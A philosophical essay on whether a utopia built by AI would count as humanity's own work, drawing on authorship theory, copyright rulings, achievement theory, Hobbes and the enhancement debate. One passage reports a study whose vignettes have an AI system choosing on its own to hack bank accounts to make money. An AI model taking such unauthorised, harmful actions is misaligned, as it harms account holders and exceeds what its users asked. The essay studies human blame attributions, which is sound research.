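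This explains why LeWitt could leave so much open. A slight wobble in a volunteer's line doesn't affect whether the wall carries that LeWitt drawing, but the colour of a saint's skin matters a good deal in a Rubens. The words "at least one" seem to make the banker an author too, though, since the picture is a portrait of his wife because he ordered one. Mag Uidhir adds that the author of a work as a portrait must also be responsible for the particular way it is a portrait. That mostly excludes the banker, although he would begin to qualify if he also dictated the pose, the gold leaf and the shade of blue.

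The power to correct a work is less important than it looks. Sol LeWitt died in 2007, and people still make his wall drawings by following his instructions. An author doesn't have to be there if the instructions settle everything the work needs. Otherwise, the author settles the rest by correcting the work, as when a film director rejects thirty takes and keeps the next. But rejecting options is a limited way of deciding. Someone who keeps one of 1,024 finished designs has answered at most ten yes-or-no questions, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Those answers can settle a great deal if the designs differ in important ways, but whoever drew the designs decided what the options were.

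Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, gives correction a larger role. Cao argues that people who create with generative AI often form and change their reasons as they work. On this view, they are authors only if they reflect on those reasons, the reasons affect what happens next, and they can reject the direction the system would take by default. Cao doesn't claim that these conditions are sufficient for authorship. LeWitt seems to fail the test because his part was over once he had written the instructions, but Cao could reply that his reasons shaped the instructions as he wrote them.

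A person can easily accept responsibility for a work they didn't make. BSPS's *Against Authorship*, which concerns scientific papers, reports a proposal to replace the single status of author with four roles, one of which is guarantor. A guarantor can vouch for a paper she didn't write, so vouching isn't sufficient for authorship. Vouching isn't necessary either, since a director who is ashamed of his film and has his name taken off it still directed it. Irvin (2005) describes a more demanding kind of responsibility in *Appropriation and authorship in contemporary art*. She argues that artists bear ultimate responsibility for whatever objectives they choose to pursue, while the nature of forgery determines a forger's main objectives. This kind of responsibility comes from choosing the aims, which is part of forming the plan.

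The woman at the door might become an author by doing something with the painting, as Marcel Duchamp did with a bottle rack. In 1914 he bought an ordinary rack and chose to treat it as a sculpture. On Mag Uidhir's account, Duchamp is the author of the sculpture *Bottle Rack*, which has the rack as a part, but not of the rack itself. Similarly, the people who found the empty city in the valley could become authors of whatever they turned it into, but not of the city they found.

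### Works with many makers

A utopia would have many makers, like a film or a cathedral. In *We Did It*, Tollefsen and Bacharach (2010) try to distinguish coauthors from mere contributors. They use the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of a joint commitment, in which people commit themselves together to doing something "as a body", acting as far as possible like a single person. Each must express to the others a readiness to commit. They think that in some cases the author is the group itself, not any set of individuals within it.

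In *Complete Artworks without Authors*, Trogdon (2024) tests this kind of account on *Casino Royale*, the 1967 James Bond spoof. It had twelve screenwriters, and the producer told its seven directors not to communicate with one another. Hardly anyone saw a complete script, and the producer later admitted that he had lost control. Trogdon suggests that the film may have no author, because some of those involved may only have wanted to fulfil their contracts and keep their reputations intact.

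Medieval cathedrals raise a different problem. *Imagining Invention* (Hillson, 2017) describes how scholars have merged the designers of thirteenth- and fourteenth-century buildings into one generalised character, the "Gothic architect". But a cathedral could take generations to build, and a mason couldn't express readiness to a glazier who hadn't been born. Either the cathedral has no single group of authors, or joint commitment must allow later builders to join a project whose founders are dead.

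People make the built utopia slowly and with many quarrels, as they would a cathedral, and in bad decades their work is as uncoordinated as the filming of *Casino Royale*. A people that argued for thirty years over four thousand pages of directions for its world, and then adopted them together, would satisfy Tollefsen and Bacharach's condition for authorship far better. On their account, directing a world could make a people its author more clearly than centuries of uncoordinated building would.

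### Where copyright law draws the line

American officials and judges have had to decide who, if anyone, is the author of AI-generated pictures and texts. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office announced that copyright can protect such output only where a human author has determined "sufficient expressive elements". People who use AI merely as an aid keep their protection, as Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* explains. The dispute was over prompts, the instructions people type into these systems. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn't Constitute Authorship* (2025) quotes the Office's view that prompts alone do not give users sufficient control, "given current generally available technology".

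The Office illustrated this with an AI-generated picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the picture contained what the prompt specified, but the system supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, the clothes under the robe, and a human hand that made no sense. The Office also said that repeated prompting would not change its conclusion.

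The best-known court case concerns the bottom of the scale. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that his "Creativity Machine" had produced on its own, naming the machine as the author. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025 and that the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) quotes the appeals court's rule that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" and notes that the justices could still take up the question in a later case.

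Jason Allen's case is closer to the banker's. He made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, and it won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) reports that he used more than 600 prompts. The Office refused to register the picture after he declined to exclude the generated parts, and he sued. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as still undecided on 7 July 2026, so there was no ruling yet on whether prompting can make someone an author.

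Even a clear ruling on copyright would leave the moral question open. Copyright is a right to stop other people from copying something, and lawmakers can have good economic reasons to grant or refuse it regardless of who deserves credit. American law treats a company as the author of what its employees write for it, although its shareholders may never have read the work. Copyright also protects expression but not ideas, so Darwin could have stopped a rival from reprinting *On the Origin of Species* but not from teaching natural selection. If a people's main contribution to its world was the idea that no child should go hungry, copyright law would not recognize that contribution.

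The Office's reasoning about control is more useful than its conclusion. The Office refers to current technology, which implies that better tools could change the answer. If a system drew exactly what a very detailed prompt specified and added nothing important, the person writing the prompt would be in much the same position as Close with his printers.

### How much credit people give

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in four countries about a character called Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin had written the post by hand, with a standard language model, or with a personalised one trained on Robin's own earlier writing. In some versions the post helped many people, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit Robin deserved. The table shows how much credit Robin lost by using AI. The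 figures in brackets are Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations, for which 0.8 is conventionally large.

| Country | Participants, all versions | Standard model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 448 | 18.5 points (0.74) | 4.2 points (0.17) |
| United States | 463 | 24.7 points (0.96) | 7.2 points (0.28) |
| China | 603 | 11.8 points (0.59) | 6.7 points (0.34) |

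The losses with the personalised model were not statistically significant. In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with handwriting, but people gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one.

Robin did no more work on the post with the personalised model than with the standard one. Participants apparently gave credit for earlier effort and ideas that had contributed to the result. The experiment doesn't show whether they cared about the effort or the ideas, and credit for a post's good effects is not quite the same as authorship. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* measured authorship directly. In two studies with 774 people in Britain, participants looked at identical paintings and saw more authorship when they believed that an artist had used a personalised system instead of a standard one, but they didn't find the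 paintings more beautiful. So people can care who made something without thinking it is better as a result.

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, found that people felt more ownership of a story when they gave the AI a longer prompt. Participants' comments suggest that they had also thought more about the plot. But feeling ownership is weak evidence of authorship, since a plagiarist may come to feel it too.

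When Robin's post spread harmful disinformation, using AI did not significantly reduce the blame in any country, and British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more when Robin used it. Earp and colleagues had predicted that using AI would reduce credit but not affect blame. They caution against comparing the credit and blame ratings directly, because participants gave them on different scales.

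Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much a user specified. About 160 British and American participants each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47 (d = 0.96 for the difference). When the user told it only to make money and it chose to hack, the ratings were 50 and 74 (d = 0.48). The ratings barely changed when the AI also chose the goal, a case closer to creating an agent that acts on its own plans.

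Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user much less when the user had given only a goal, whereas Earp and colleagues' participants still blamed Robin. But Robin had published the post without reading it properly, while the user who asked for money had done nothing obviously careless. The results also concern crimes, so they may not carry over to credit. Someone who asks for money can say she never wanted the robbery that followed, but someone who asks for a good world and gets it can't say the result was unwanted.

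### Three orders to the visitor

Now suppose that three peoples each send the visitor an order, and that each gets a world it likes.

The first people sends the four thousand pages, which settle everything from the text of the constitution to the location of the parks. The visitor follows them exactly and decides only details like the thickness of the water pipes. If the whole people debated and adopted the plan, they are the authors of their world as surely as Close is the author of his print. If three hundred experts wrote the plan while everyone else was busy, the experts are the authors, and the world is about as much everyone else's work as a constitution their government adopted without asking them.

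Another people sends the visitor twenty pages of requirements, including that nobody go hungry, that governments face elections, and that every language now spoken survive. The visitor designs the rest. These people are at least partly the authors of their world's democracy and its freedom from hunger, but not of its schools or courts, and in most respects they are patrons. They could become authors of much more if the visitor sent them drafts for ten years and rebuilt whatever they rejected, as Rubens repainted his pupils' work. But they would need to reject drafts for reasons of their own, because a people that just turned down designs until it got tired would have decided very little.

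The last people writes "make things good". It does not meet Mag Uidhir's stricter clause, because it had no part in determining the particular way its world is good. A second people with a different history could have sent the same words, and if the visitor would have built the same world for both, nothing in that world depends on who asked for it. Like the people who signed a one-sentence request, the last people is responsible for its utopia but is not its author.

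The visitor might instead study the last people's songs, laws and quarrels, and build a world to suit them. The results for Robin's personalised model suggest that many observers would then give the people more credit for it. But Cao distinguishes predicting a person's past preferences from responding to her present reasons. A system may have a record that an artist used to like blue without registering whether she has reason to use it in this painting. A world designed from a people's archives would resemble their own work, as a clever pupil's picture can resemble a Rubens, but they would not have decided anything in it.

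The people with the four thousand pages have a better claim, but the visitor built their world without them. Builders discover that the ground is too soft for the tower, or that children won't sit still for the planned lessons, and they change the plan. These people never had the chance to learn such things. Cao would therefore give them full credit only if they could change the plan as the work went on. On Mag Uidhir's view, not doing the labour doesn't reduce their authorship, just as it didn't reduce LeWitt's.

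## Whether a future built by our AI is our own work

Suppose the people who wrote the four thousand pages had also built the visitor. They might then say that everything it made was theirs, because they made it. Applied to artificial intelligence, the argument goes like this:

1. Humans made the AI.
2. The AI made the future.
3. Whoever makes a maker also makes whatever that maker makes.
4. So humans made the future.

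If the argument is sound, nothing our own AI makes can be a gift from outside, and a utopia it supplied would count as a built utopia.

The third premise, that whoever makes a maker also makes its works, is true of some makers but not others. An engineer who designs a machine for stamping out pins can fairly say that she makes pins. But Leopold and Anna Maria Mozart made Wolfgang, and Leopold taught him music, yet neither of them composed *The Magic Flute*. The premise also has an implausible consequence. Suppose aliens seeded the young Earth with its first living cells, and humanity evolved from them and then spent centuries building its utopia. If the premise were true, that utopia would be the aliens' work, and humans would never have made anything.

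A defender can reply that the aliens had no idea what they were starting, whereas people who build an AI to make a good world know what they are doing. This is a good reply, but it requires giving up the third premise. It implies that people make what their creation makes only if they bring it about in the right way, so the argument now depends on what the right way is.

A weaker version of the argument could claim only that an AI's human origin makes its gift less alien. A man whose daughter builds him a house didn't build it himself, but he knows her and a good deal about her motives. In the same way, a future built by our AI might be less alien to us without being our own work.

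### Difficulty and competence

The philosopher Gwen Bradford's (2016) theory of achievement, which she summarises in *Featured Philosop-her*, helps to say what the right way is. An achievement, she argues, is a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product need not be worth anything, since being on top of a mountain has no value in itself. Because the process must be difficult, tying his shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people, and reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter hardly counts. Because it must be competent, working hard towards a goal with a hopelessly confused idea of what one is doing is not an achievement, though some luck is allowed, as in the development of penicillin.

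Bradford thinks achievement has value for its own sake because it exercises two characteristic human capacities, the will and reason. This supports preferring the built utopia, whose people exercised both for centuries. How much less people in the given utopia would exercise them depends on how many difficult things they still did.

If thousands of developers worked for decades to build a very capable AI, they would meet the difficulty condition. But we also have to ask what they achieved. In 2005 the French pilot Didier Delsalle landed a helicopter on the summit of Everest. This was difficult and took skill, and he deserved credit for it, but nobody credits him with climbing the mountain. Similarly, developers who made an AI that ended poverty would have achieved something enormous, but it wouldn't follow that they had achieved everything the AI did on the way.

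Competence is harder to assess. According to *Succeeding Competently* (von Kriegstein, 2019), Bradford measures it by a person's justified true beliefs about how her actions lead to the result. A belief has more weight if it covers more of the causal chain. Her degree of competence is the total weight of the beliefs she has, divided by the total weight of those she could have.

Suppose there are only four things for developers to know, with invented weights. The fact that the project will lead to a good world has a weight of 10, because it covers the whole chain. The fact that the training will produce an AI that cares about people has a weight of 4. How the AI will design courts and how it will run hospitals have weights of 3 each. Developers who know only the first two have a competence of 14/20 = 0.7. If they only have a hunch that the project will lead to a good world, it doesn't count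 as knowledge, and their competence falls to 4/20 = 0.2. So on this measure, developers can be ignorant of nearly all the details and still do fairly well, but only if they have good reason to expect the whole project to work.

Bradford's own example of this kind of ignorance is Rudy, who drives well but thinks AA batteries power his car. She holds that he competently drives from A to B but doesn't competently move the pistons, and that he would be a more competent driver if he understood the engine. Von Kriegstein objects that learning about engines would make Rudy a better mechanic but no better at driving to B. On his account, people reach a goal competently only if their actions make success likely and they choose those actions for that reason.

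The two accounts can disagree about whether an AI developer has achieved a good future. Suppose a company switches on an AI that it thinks has a one-in-five chance of turning out well, and the result is a utopia. On von Kriegstein's account, the company didn't achieve a good future, because its actions never made one likely. Bradford allows that an extremely unlikely success can be an achievement if the process involved enough competence, so she could give the company some credit, though perhaps not much. On either account, a company that had made success very likely would have a good claim to have brought about *a* good future.

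Most people could claim much less. A bus driver in Lyon who had no part in the project did nothing difficult to help create the new world and made no part of it more likely. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that people who use AI in their work may match a competent practitioner's output, but they have bypassed the activity that would have made them competent. If an AI built a people's institutions, the citizens could have courts as good as those of wise lawmakers without acquiring the lawmakers' wisdom.

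Taking part in the last stage would not help the bus driver much. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, discusses the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo had no arms, so a DeepMind employee sat opposite Lee and put the stones where the program recommended. Nyholm asks whether the employee had gained the ability to play at that level. He considers the idea that people can extend their minds into the tools they use, so that a program and a person, or perhaps a whole group of people, might form a single thinking system. But anyone who could read the coordinates could have done the employee's job.

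The employee, Aja Huang, was also one of AlphaGo's main programmers. He shared in a great achievement by helping to program it, but a child could have placed the stones. Citizens who poured the concrete for an AI's hospitals would be like someone who only placed the stones, unless they had also helped make the AI or the plans.

### The achievement gap

*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) examines an argument by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm that AI threatens meaningful work by reducing people's chances to achieve things in it. They call the result an "achievement gap", in which something good happens and nobody can take the credit. The idea parallels an earlier worry in AI ethics about responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and nobody is to blame.

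Danaher and Nyholm think people who supervise machines are less exposed to this than people who maintain them or follow their instructions. Engineers who design a car and send the plans to a robot factory still play a large part in making it. But AlphaGo worked out strategies that surprised its designers, and Danaher and Nyholm deny that the designers were meaningfully responsible for its winning moves. If that is right, the makers of an AI that designs a civilisation are not responsible for the AI's best ideas either.

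Critics argue that the achievement gap is smaller than claimed. Daniel Tigard, in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts that automation threatens people's achievements at work but argues that talk of achievement gaps rests on conceptual ambiguities. Scripter argues that automation can replace some achievements with others or spread them among more people, and that workers may lose something better described as autonomy. This description would fit people who take pride in running an AI's hospitals well but had no say in how the hospitals work.

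In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan argues that a machine's superior performance does not in itself make human achievements less valuable. A fighter jet is faster than Usain Bolt, but that doesn't make his running less impressive. The argument is convincing for sprinting and Go, where people mainly value the performance, but less so for results that people want for their own sake, because once an AI has wiped out the liver parasite, nobody else can do it. Karlan accepts that AI may displace people from some valuable achievements, particularly in unequal societies, where great achievements take resources that many people lack.

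Philosophers also disagree about whether the machine achieves anything. Phillip Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* (2023) that AlphaGo's victory has the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's theory, and that the achievement is AlphaGo's own. Karlan doubts this because Go doesn't seem difficult for AlphaGo, and it is unclear whether the program has the beliefs that competence requires. Neither view gives humanity credit for a good future built by AI, which would be the AI's achievement if Kieval is right and perhaps nobody's if Karlan is.

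Kieval also notes that if achievements are valuable because they exercise distinctively human capacities, an AI's achievements might have no value as achievements. A utopia made by AI would then be worth only what its hospitals, art and peace are worth. In *Coopting Artificial Achievement*, Sharadin (2023) is more optimistic. He expects a boom in artificial achievement to produce a boom in public value, which everyone can enjoy without using it up, and he thinks people should celebrate that. Someone who prefers the built utopia could celebrate it too, since people can be very glad of things they didn't make.

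### Hobbes's author and actor

For Hobbes, a person can be the "author" of things he neither planned nor caused. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, he compares a representative who acts on someone's authority to a stage actor, who speaks someone else's words. In chapter 17, people create a state when each agrees with every other to authorise all the actions of one man or one assembly. He concludes in chapter 18 that no subject can accuse the sovereign of wronging him, because the subject would be accusing himself.

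If an AI could be the actor, everyone who had authorised it would be an author of the courts and hospitals it built, including people who couldn't have designed them. Hobbes's actors are human, but lawyers are developing a similar idea for machines. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that the law should treat AI systems as agents that are not persons, and attribute their conduct to identifiable human principals.

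Hobbes puts several conditions on authorisation. The author must be capable of owning actions. A bridge is not, so an overseer who represents it must get his authority from its owner or governor. People can authorise only what they have a right to do themselves, and they are not bound when a representative exceeds his commission. A crowd becomes one person only with the consent of each of its members. Hobbes holds that someone who votes against the chosen sovereign must still accept the majority's choice, on the grounds that he tacitly agreed to do so by joining the assembly. The bus driver in Lyon was never invited to an assembly about AI. If a company switched its system on without asking her, she authorised nothing, and deciding what would count as asking her raises the same difficulties as any collective consent.

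Even full authorisation doesn't make people authors in the usual sense. If a woman gives her solicitor power of attorney to buy her a house, and he buys a cottage by the sea, the cottage and the debt are hers, but she didn't choose the cottage, let alone build it. Hobbes goes much further and calls a man whom the sovereign punishes for rebelling the author of his own punishment. He wanted to leave subjects without grounds for complaint. An author in his sense has to answer for what happens, whether or not she shaped any of it.

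People can also be blamed for a result more easily than they can earn credit for it, because, as Earp and colleagues argue, recklessness or negligence can be enough for blame. A society that carelessly authorised an AI might therefore share the blame if the AI ruined the world, but deserve little credit if it made the world wonderful.

Still, representation seems to help people make things together. The British can reasonably say that they created the National Health Service in 1948, although most of them only voted, paid taxes or went to the doctor. But British ministers, officials, doctors and nurses did most of the work, and authorisation connected everyone else to it. Suppose the government had instead paid a foreign firm to design the whole service and staff it from abroad. The voters would have authorised it just as fully, but they would have been more like customers. An AI that does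 all the work leaves people in that position, unless its work counts as theirs.

### Who "we" are

The claim that "we" made the AI sounds natural, but the people who made it might be a very small part of humanity.

If only a few companies build the AI, perhaps they can still achieve something on behalf of humanity. When Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in 1969, many people who had nothing to do with the Apollo programme felt that humanity had done it. But collective self-authorship requires people to take part in shaping their institutions. If a single engineer built a utopia in her shed while everyone else was asleep, the others might be proud that a human being did it, but they would have had no part in shaping the institutions they live under. A company's sincere promise to build its AI for the benefit of all humanity makes people beneficiaries, but it doesn't make them authors. A trustee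 who manages a child's inheritance also acts for the child's benefit, and the child is still not an author of the trustee's decisions.

A public programme would give citizens a better claim to the result as their own work. Suppose that a parliament funds the programme, citizens argue about what the AI should do, and over twenty years they elect three governments that change its instructions. Citizens would then have authorised the work and directed some of it. Few of them would understand the technology, but a people can be competent through some of its members, as a hospital can perform heart surgery although its accountant can't. Only the country that ran the programme would have this claim. For the rest of the world, the result would come from foreigners, as the Swedish chemical did for the Algerians.

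Alternatively, "we" could include everyone whose writing the developers used. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024) point out in *(Un)stable diffusions* that generative AI could not exist without public data and public participation. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* describes how researchers have categorized the human contributors to AI art. The lists it reports include programmers, dataset curators, trainers and users, but not the people who made the pictures in the datasets.

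Suppose a plumber spent his evenings answering strangers' questions about boilers on an internet forum, and a company later trained its AI on his answers and the writing of millions of others. He helped cause whatever the AI did next, and writing clear answers may have been difficult. But he was trying to help people fix boilers and had no beliefs about a future civilisation, so he fails Bradford's competence condition. He also didn't authorise what the AI did, because nobody asked him. Robin could claim some credit for what the personalised model wrote, but unlike the plumber, Robin had chosen to use the model.

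The plumber has a stronger claim to credit on Kant's view of history, which attributes to the species results that nobody intended. Someone who agrees with Kant can't deny him credit on the grounds that he didn't know what he was contributing to. They would have to argue that the AI, rather than people, did the reasoning that turned his answers into a civilisation.

### An obedient AI and one that outgrows its makers

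Two hypothetical companies each make an AI. The first company's AI carries out its makers' detailed intentions, down to court procedure. The second company's AI soon understands justice, medicine and music better than its makers do, and it builds a world better than any they could have conceived. The table shows who meets which condition.

| | Did something difficult | Competently caused this world | Authorised it, in Hobbes's sense |
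|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of the obedient AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone else | No | No | Only if they authorised the makers |
| Makers of the AI that outgrew them | Yes | Only that it would be good | Yes, if they set no limits |
| Everyone else | No | No | Only if they authorised the AI or its makers |

The makers of the obedient AI do not obviously fail any condition for the world being their own work. They formed the plan, the details follow it, and they know why the result came out as it did. People who later bought copies and got their own worlds by typing for an afternoon would fail the difficulty condition. But the better the AI obeys its makers, the more completely the world is the work of those few people. Everyone else receives a utopia from a small group who may also continue to rule them.

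The makers whose AI outgrew them lack the competence that achievement requires. According to Epoché Magazine's *How to drive a car*, Bradford requires achievers to have the right sort of understanding of the final product, and these makers could not even conceive of theirs. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* describes the philosopher Andreas Matthias's similar worry about blame, that programmers cannot be to blame for what a self-learning system does if they could not foresee it. Some philosophers deny that this leaves a gap in responsibility, and one of their suggestions is that AI systems might themselves be responsible, as organisations can be. If so, the system could presumably take the credit as well.

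On von Kriegstein's account, the AI's makers could still have achieved something. If they made a good world very likely, and acted as they did for that reason, they competently made the world good, but they did not in the same way bring about its particular courts or music. Hobbes would disagree about the courts and music, because he held that anyone who authorises another person without limit is the author of everything that person does on their authority, even what they could not have imagined.

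The makers of the AI resemble a village music teacher whose pupil becomes a great composer. She taught him well and always thought he would surpass her, so his education is her achievement, but she didn't write his symphonies. The villagers may still say that their village produced the symphonies, because the composer is one of them. Humanity could say the same of its AI's works only if the AI counted as one of us.

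## Enhanced humans and whether their achievements count

The visitor could also improve people and let them build the utopia themselves. Suppose it gives every adult a better memory, more patience and a quicker grasp of mathematics, then leaves forever. Over the next sixty years people quarrel, vote, cure the liver parasite and set up courts and hospitals they design themselves. Leopold Mozart didn't compose his son's operas by fathering and teaching him, so it seems that the visitor didn't build this utopia by improving the people who did.

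Some philosophers would still give enhanced people only part of the credit for their achievements. They argue that changing someone's mind or body can lessen the value of what she does with it, or stop her from seeing her life as her own.

### Credit for the player and credit for the pharmacist

People usually object to enhancement because it is dangerous, unfair or forced on someone. In *Beyond Therapy*, a paper for the US President's Council on Bioethics, which he chaired, Kass (2003) thought that something would still be wrong with a safe drug that everybody could have. A person who studies or practises can see how her efforts improve her, as when facing frightening things gradually teaches her to cope with fear. A drug or an implant acts directly on her brain, and she feels the effects without understanding them. Kass wrote that an achievement is "detachable from the agent whose achievement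 it purports to be" to the extent that such an intervention produces it. He doubted that someone would know physics if computer chips downloaded a textbook into her brain.

Kass accepted some drug use. He thought a surgeon who takes something to steady her hands isn't cheating, because the drug isn't the source of her skill, and that a student who drinks coffee to stay alert still does the learning herself. But his demand for an intelligible link between effort and improvement is hard to apply consistently. Sleep strengthens memory without any effort or understanding on the sleeper's part, and nobody thinks less of an exam result because the candidate slept well.

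In *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, a paper for the same council, Sandel (2002) wrote that as drugs contribute more to a player's performance, admiration shifts from the player to his pharmacist. In his extreme case, implanted chips perfect a batter's swing so that he hits a home run off every pitch in the strike zone, and the home runs are the inventor's achievement.

Sandel saw much merit in this account, but he thought the deeper fault was "hyper-agency", a drive to remake nature to suit ourselves that overlooks how our talents are gifts. He compared two baseball players, Pete Rose, who succeeded by grit, and Joe DiMaggio, who made a great natural gift look effortless. Sandel thought the point of sport was excellence rather than striving, and that excellence partly consists in displaying talents the athlete did nothing to deserve. On this view, a drug is objectionable for more than the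 effort it saves. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004) he added that enhancement makes people responsible for too much, so that a coach who now blames a player for standing in the wrong place may one day blame him for being too short.

This makes Sandel's argument hard to use in defence of the built utopia. The people the visitor improved know that their talents are gifts, and it was the visitor who wanted to remake human nature. Kant, who wanted humanity to owe its perfection to itself, is much closer to the attitude Sandel criticises. Kamm (2006), in *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?*, asks whether a desire for mastery motivates enhancement, and whether it would make enhancement wrong if it did. A doctor who takes a memory drug, for example, may only want to remember her patients' names.

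### Habermas on seeing oneself as an author

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas accepted parents changing their children's genes to prevent serious disease, but not to improve a healthy child. New Humanist's *getting better all the time* quotes him as writing that such improvements tie a person to "rejected, but irreversible intentions of third parties" and keep him from spontaneously seeing himself as "the undivided author of his own life". Suppose musical parents give their daughter perfect pitch because they want a violinist. If she hates the violin, she can quit her lessons, but she can't reverse the genetic change.

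Sandel replied that no child chooses her own genes, so they would be left to chance if her parents did not intervene. New Humanist makes a similar point about history, since every generation lives with decisions that earlier ones made. Neither reply addresses what Habermas finds special about the case, that the daughter has to live with another person's plan for her. Raz, too, distinguished deliberate interference from natural conditions that leave a person with the same choices. Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* raises a different objection, that Habermas may misunderstand how far genes shape a person.

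Even if Habermas is right, his objection applies only to some gifts of ability. Adults who asked for better memories and could give them up again are not bound by someone else's intentions that they reject. Their children might be, if they inherited the change. "Undivided" authorship is also a demanding standard. Raz thought people were only part authors of their lives, and that this was enough for autonomy.

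### Coffee, schooling and harder problems

Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, set out the general argument against enhanced achievement roughly like this:

1. When someone reaches a goal by using an enhancer, this undermines her reaching it through substantial effort and ability of her own.
2. The value of an achievement depends on substantial effort and ability of one's own.
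3. So enhancers undermine the value of the achievements people reach with them.

Defenders of enhancement usually attack the first premise by pointing out how many enhancers people already use. *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg 2009) treats education and caffeine as enhancements, along with drugs and implants. The bioethicist John Harris and six colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2008 that enhancing drugs belong in the same general category as schooling and information technology. Writing is an even better example, because hardly any mathematician could keep a forty-page proof in her head without it, yet she still gets full credit for the proof.

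These examples show that using an enhancer doesn't in itself take away credit, but some enhancers still might. Gordon and colleagues think it matters whether the enhancer assists a person's own efforts or determines the result by itself. They imagine two bad-tempered women who cheat on their taxes. Alison spends years reforming herself, while Beth takes a pill that instantly gives her the same character. Gordon and colleagues allow that Beth's improvement may be a lesser achievement, even if it lasts just as well. But they expect any realistic enhancer to work more like a good teacher, and one of their examples is an AI that helps people examine their moral reasons.

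Another reply is that enhanced people can attempt harder things. A climber with better lungs can choose a steeper face, and a cleverer mathematician can take on problems that would have defeated her before. Bradford's theory, on which the same act can be an achievement for one person and not for another, supports this. But the reply works better for mathematics, where there are always more problems, than for ending hunger, which can be done only once. If the visitor made people so capable that they could end hunger in an afternoon, they might go on to do great things, but ending hunger would hardly be an achievement. If they also couldn't fail, some philosophers would value the success still less. Harris himself and Nicholas Agar have connected the value of achievements with the possibility of failure.

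So someone who cares about achievement might want the visitor to give a smaller improvement that still leaves sixty years of hard work. But the liver parasite would go on killing people during those years. Gordon and colleagues ask how many people should die or suffer while Alison takes her time, and answer that plausibly none should. They don't claim that their opponents disagree, since a person can think the pill makes an achievement less valuable and still think it right to take it.

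### What people dislike about smart pills

Kass and Sandel both set fairness aside to reach what they thought was the real problem. Faber, Savulescu and Douglas (2016), in *Why is Cognitive Enhancement Deemed Unacceptable?*, asked whether ordinary people's objections also rest on something other than fairness. They reanalysed the answers of 94 Americans who had never taken cognitive enhancement drugs. Each had read about Alex, a student who takes prescription "smart pills" while preparing for his exams, and then rated several statements from 1 to 7. About 59 per cent thought that taking such drugs was unacceptable, and 31 per cent disagreed.

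| Judgment | Agreed | Disagreed | Share of the variation in unacceptability ratings it accounts for alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pills are unfair, or cheating | 60% | 28% | about 36% |
| Doing well would be a hollow achievement | 46% | 41% | about 30% |
| Alex would not deserve praise | 33% | 51% | about 28% |

Each judgment predicts disapproval on its own. But when Faber and colleagues put all three into one statistical model, only unfairness remained a significant predictor. Together, the three accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in disapproval, hardly more than unfairness alone.

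If that explanation is right, unfairness is another confound. In a world where the visitor improved everyone equally, nobody would have an unfair advantage, and much of the objection should disappear. This explanation calls for caution, because the three judgments were closely correlated (0.76 to 0.78), which makes it hard to separate their effects in so small a group. An exam is also a contest, so it brings cheating to mind in a way that building a hospital does not. Finally, the study was a survey, so it could not show what causes what. Faber and colleagues point out that people may call the pills unfair because they already disapprove of them, or may find them unfair because they think the success undeserved.

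*Enhancement and desert* reports another study by Faber and collaborators, which did compare success with and without a drug. Participants read about someone who completed a demanding mental task. They attributed the success less to her, and thought it less deserved, if she had taken a cognitive enhancer. This fits with the survey, in which half the participants thought Alex deserved praise, since a person can deserve praise but less of it than someone who worked without the drug. So people seem to give less credit for enhanced achievements, but it is less clear that this is why they disapprove of enhancement.

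### One mathematician and three changes

Suppose a mathematician has worked for six years on a conjecture about knots. She begins taking a pill that lets her concentrate for eight hours a day instead of four, and a year later she proves it. She may have needed the pill to do it, but she also needed sleep and a salary. The pill would have helped a dentist concentrate for just as long. Every idea in the proof comes from her own training, guesses and mistakes, so the proof is hers.

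Now suppose she instead has an implant containing a powerful program for finding proofs. Over breakfast it occurs to her to cut a surface along a certain curve, and this feels like any other good idea of hers. But she can't tell from the feeling whose idea it is. In 1976 an American judge decided that George Harrison had unknowingly copied the tune of "My Sweet Lord" from an older song. It doesn't matter that her idea came without effort, since the mathematician Henri Poincaré said one of his came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus. But Poincaré's idea grew out of his own earlier work, while hers came from a program that would have given the dentist the same idea.

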